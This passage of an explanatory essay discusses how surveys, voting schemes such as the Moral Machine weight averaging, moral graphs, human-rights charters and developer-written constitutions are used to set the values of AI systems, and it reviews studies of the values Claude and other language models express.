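People may also have adjusted their wishes to what they could get. Philosophers call such wishes *adaptive preferences*, a term associated with Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983). The economist Amartya Sen drew attention to a health survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health. Widows were among the most deprived people in Bengal, but hardly any of them described themselves this way, apparently because they had learned to expect little.

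Adaptation weakens one of the remedies for unfair majorities, which is to give more weight to the people a question affects most. If women have adapted to being shut out of politics, counting only their answers may still produce a majority for male leaders. But outsiders can easily abuse the idea of adaptation by using it to dismiss any contentment they dislike. A survey answer can't show whether someone has adapted, since a woman who considered politics and decided against it may give the same answer as one who never had the chance.

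Survey answers also leave out people's reasons. Two respondents may give the same answer about women in leadership, one because they think God reserves leadership for men, and the other because she thinks voters won't take orders from a woman, which she regrets. The difference matters when a model advises a woman on whether to run for mayor. Klingefjord and colleagues give an example in which reasons bring people closer together. Asked how a chatbot should answer a Christian girl considering an abortion, some people start from freedom and others from authority, which sound incompatible. When they explain what they would pay attention to, one side wants to help her choose without imposing an agenda, and the other wants to help her find more experienced people in her life, so a chatbot could do both.

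Finally, people may not want an AI system to share their own values, as when Americans voted for an impartial chatbot. *ValueCompass* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) therefore asked people which values an AI assistant should uphold in a given situation, such as health care. Participants rated 56 values, and many endorsed national security, which the language models tested largely rejected. The study had only 112 participants for 28 combinations of country and situation, an average of four people for each combination, so it is more useful as a model for better questionnaires than as a description of any country.

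### Why public opinion still counts

A target set without surveys still depends on human judgment. Someone has to write it, whether a philosopher, a judge or a company employee, and that person's moral opinion is a fact about what somebody thinks, just as a survey percentage is a fact about what many people think. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) makes a similar point, noting that even ethicists don't agree on the true principles. This argument shows that the alternatives to surveys face the same gap between "is" and "ought", but not that surveys are better at crossing it.

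An argument from earlier work for using survey answers is that combining many people's moral views may cancel out individual mistakes, leaving a judgment better than any single person's. The mathematics supports this when each person is more likely to be right than wrong. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of judging a question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if a shared prejudice lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority is right only about 2% of the time, and adding more people makes the result worse. The question about leaders raises this concern about shared prejudice.

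The better reply is about legitimacy, since a rule can be right and still be an imposition on the people who have to live under it. Klingefjord and colleagues call a target legitimate if the people a model affects would recognise and endorse the values behind it. Political theorists also ask whether a process consulted the right people and counted their views properly. Public attitudes matter directly for these questions, even when the public is mistaken about what is right. Concern for legitimacy also explains why Rawls's overlapping consensus appeals to people who would never settle a moral question by majority vote.

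Legitimacy supports the premise that people should have a say in the rules of a technology that affects them, which is a weaker premise than majority rule. It doesn't justify preferring male candidates, since the women who lose out are also among the people affected. It also requires different data, because World Values Survey questions about political leaders don't measure how people want a chatbot to behave.

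### A vote on whom a car should hit

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) was a descriptive study that later became the basis for an ambitious attempt to turn public opinion directly into moral decisions. It used an online game, offered in ten languages, in which players decide what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. For example, they choose whether it should hit a barrier and kill its passengers or swerve into people crossing the road. People from 233 countries and territories took part. They generally preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

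Noothigattu and colleagues, who included three of the game's creators, used its data to build a system that could decide for the car. They had 18,254,285 choices from 1,303,778 people, about 14 per person. The system describes each outcome $x$ with 23 numbers, such as how many girls, doctors or dogs die and whether they were crossing legally. It then estimates a set of weights $\beta_i$ for each person $i$, which show how each feature affected that person's choices. In an emergency there is no time to consult a million models, so the researchers averaged the weights in advance:

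$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\beta_i$$

The car multiplies each feature of an outcome by its average weight, adds up the results, and chooses the outcome with the highest total.

Averaging weights can overrule a majority. Suppose two people favour outcome A by 0.2 points each and a third favours B by 1.0. The average is 0.2 points in favour of B, so the car chooses B even though two of the three people prefer A. In this method, a large margin mostly means that someone chose consistently, so consistent players count for more.

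The researchers proved that, once the preferences are in this averaged form, the best-known voting rules all accept the outcome with the highest total. The rules agree because the averaged model no longer contains the opposing camps that make them pick different winners from the same ballots.

In tests, the shortcut chose the same outcome as a simulated vote of the players 98.2% of the time with two possible outcomes, and 95.1% with ten. These figures measure how closely the average matches the vote, and the researchers claim only that the system's decisions are arguably "credible". *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects that a credible decision isn't necessarily ethical. If players prefer saving slim people to saving fat ones, the car will too. A designer can delete features that seem unfair to use, such as race, but that is the designer's own ethical choice,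 not the players'. The result then neither reflects the culture accurately nor has an ethical basis of its own.

The electorate is also hard to defend, because the players volunteered, and those who described their background were mostly college-educated men in their twenties and thirties. LaCroix adds that people in countries with easy internet access are bound to be over-represented. A later analysis, *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), treats each of 137 countries as one voter. This stops the countries with the most players from dominating but brings back the problems of equal-country weighting.

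Noothigattu and colleagues accept that players may have been poorly informed and that using gender or profession to decide who lives is contentious. They expect much of the error from careless answers to cancel out, and they want later versions to add legal or ethical principles and let the vote decide only what those principles leave open. Some of them also used much the same method to build a system for a food charity in Pittsburgh, where the voters were a few dozen donors, volunteers, staff and representatives of organisations that receive food. These voters knew the problem and had to live with the outcome, so their votes have a better claim to legitimacy than a million answers from players of a game.

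### Looking for wiser values

A survey in 1700 would probably have found few people who wanted to abolish slavery, and a model trained to match it would have helped keep opinion where it was. Klingefjord and colleagues argue more generally that people's values improve as they face new situations and notice things they had missed. Averaging values, or choosing the ones with the broadest support, therefore selects "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge" and discards what some people have already learned.

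Their alternative, the moral graph, begins with an interview. A chatbot asks someone how a model should answer a difficult request. If they reply with a slogan, it asks what they paid attention to when they faced a similar choice. The resulting "values card" lists those considerations. About 97% of participants got a card, including some who started with slogans such as "Abortion is murder".

To compare two values, the researchers have GPT-4 write a short story about someone who moves from value A to value B, and ask participants whether that person has become wiser. B counts as wiser if it clarifies what was important about A, or balances A with something else that matters, so that the person no longer needs A in that situation. If most participants agree, the graph gets an arrow from A to B. The researchers then use PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages, to find the best-supported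 values. It passes support along the arrows, so if people judge B wiser than A and C wiser than B, some of A's support reaches C, even if hardly anyone originally proposed C.

Besides abortion, the American test covered a disobedient child and the weapons used in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. It produced 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop of circular judgments. To see whether relevant experience counted for more, the researchers looked at 60 conversations with women who had had or considered an abortion. These women mentioned the value "informed autonomy" most often. As more participants made comparisons, it rose in the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes.

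That result is encouraging, but it concerns one value on one question. The stories may also have steered people, because the researchers told GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story could sway the vote. They had not yet trained a model on the graph. The method also doesn't solve Hume's problem, since an arrow still records only which value most people think is wiser. It does improve the evidence, because participants judge reasons they can read, and a view that starts with few supporters can still win.

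### Human rights as a limit

Gabriel suggests using human rights as a limit, which would keep the survey but rule out some answers. If a human rights charter forbids discrimination by sex, the model wouldn't favour male candidates, however many people wanted it to. The charter supplies a moral premise that doesn't depend on the survey results.

Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, tested how such a limit relates to cultural representation. They gave WVS questions to five models and compared the answers with those of people in each country. Three language models then judged, by majority vote, whether each answer violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or one of three regional charters, from South-East Asia (ASEAN), the Arab world and Africa. On a sample of 150 answers, these verdicts matched human judgments 91% of the time.

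| Model | Closeness to democratic countries | Answers violating the Universal Declaration | Answers violating the ASEAN declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.42 | 13.9% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4 | 0.40 | 11.9% | 13.5% |
| Llama-3 | 0.38 | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| BLOOM | 0.30 | 15.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen | 0.30 | 14.0% | 13.7% |

The first column is a rank correlation. A higher number means the model's answers were more like those of people in democratic countries, one component of being WEIRD. Zhou and colleagues see a tension between representing more cultures and respecting rights, because BLOOM and Qwen, the least WEIRD models, violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights two to four percentage points more often than GPT-4. For example, BLOOM agreed that a man who can't father children is not a real man.

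The tension is plausible, since some populations do reject equal treatment, but these numbers are weak evidence for it. GPT-3.5 and Qwen differ widely in the first column but are almost equal in the second. The pattern reverses on the ASEAN declaration, which GPT-3.5 violated most often. GPT-3.5 also agreed that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is. GPT-4 violated all four charters least often, perhaps because its developers trained it more carefully, which would have little to do with whose culture it reflects.

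The scoring also runs into the is–ought problem. GPT-4 and BLOOM answered that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running in elections, and the judges counted this as a violation of political rights. But the question was about how often this happens, and a model can report an abuse without approving of it. Some of the answers counted as violations may therefore be accurate descriptions.

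Someone still has to interpret a rights limit. The two researchers who checked the sample by hand agreed on 88% of the answers and differed mainly over gender equality and discrimination. They also disagreed about whether not wanting drug addicts as neighbours violates anyone's rights or is a personal preference. The choice of charter needs defending too, because much of Africa and Asia was under colonial rule when the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration in 1948. Zhou and colleagues partly answer this objection by pointing out that the later regional charters share the Declaration's core commitments to dignity and equality.

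### When a developer writes the principles

AI companies mostly write their models' principles themselves. The best-known example is Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which relies mainly on cultivating good judgment in the model rather than on clear rules. Its lead authors are Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, and other contributors include Anthropic staff and several Claude models. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, notes that the 79-page document explains why Claude should behave in certain ways as well as how. For instance, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

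Giving reasons addresses one weakness of survey answers, because readers can examine an argument and reject it. But a good argument doesn't give the people affected a say. *Living constitutions* (2026) calls Anthropic's new constitution illegitimate because it justifies itself and reads like an internal company guideline, whereas earlier versions relied on recognised outside sources. That conclusion is too strong if a justification can be sound whoever writes it, but the objection does point to the lack of public approval in Anthropic's method. Outside reviewers commented on the text, but no public process approved it.

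Written principles also leave many choices open. Researchers at Anthropic gave twelve leading models from several companies scenarios in which two values conflict, and found many cases where the models behaved differently from one another. Anthropic therefore has to study which values its models express in practice. Its *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, sampled 309,815 conversations in 20 languages with three Claude models. After adjusting for topic, task and the values users expressed, it found that Claude showed more warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and more rigour in English and Russian. Two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, may therefore come away with different impressions of how good it is.

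Anthropic did not choose these differences and isn't sure how many are desirable, since languages have different conversational customs. The constitution doesn't specify how values should vary between languages. The method is also fairly coarse, because its four dimensions capture only 15% of the variation in expressed values. The Decoder points out that Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels, so a Claude model was evaluating Claude models.

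Pourdavood compared Claude with the WVS, using 55 questions on which countries differ widely. Claude Sonnet 4's answers correlated most strongly with those of Germany (0.86) and least with those of Libya (0.28), while the United States ranked only 14th. On 31 of the 47 questions with enough repeated answers, Claude's position fell outside the range of country averages. Pourdavood also turned the questions into requests for advice. Mentioning that the user was writing from Egypt or Bangladesh, for example, hardly changed the position behind the advice, and Claude explicitly deferred to the user's culture or values in only 3.5% of its replies.

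Pourdavood suggests that principles such as choosing the least discriminatory response push a model's answers to the end of the scale. The study can't separate the effect of these principles from the effect of the training text, and both models it tested came out before the 2026 constitution. The comparison also exaggerates how unusual Claude is, because it sets one respondent's answers against national averages. Claude rated the justifiability of homosexuality 10 out of 10, and the highest national average was 9.02. But if 80% of a country's people answer 10 and the rest answer 5, the national average is 9 even though most people gave the same answer as Claude.

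Being more extreme than every country's average isn't necessarily a fault, either. Claude gave the lowest possible rating, 1, to parents beating their children, while national averages ranged from 1.23 to 6.01. Anyone who thinks beating children is wrong will prefer Claude's answer to the averages. Claude's answer on income is harder to judge. On a scale from 1 for making incomes more equal to 10 for greater incentives for individual effort, Claude answered 2, and no country's average was below 4.37. That gap is too large to be explained by Claude's answer being near the end of the scale, and no human rights charter requires a 2. Anthropic can't learn the right answer from the survey, but the results show that Claude takes a side in an ordinary political dispute, far from the average in every country surveyed.
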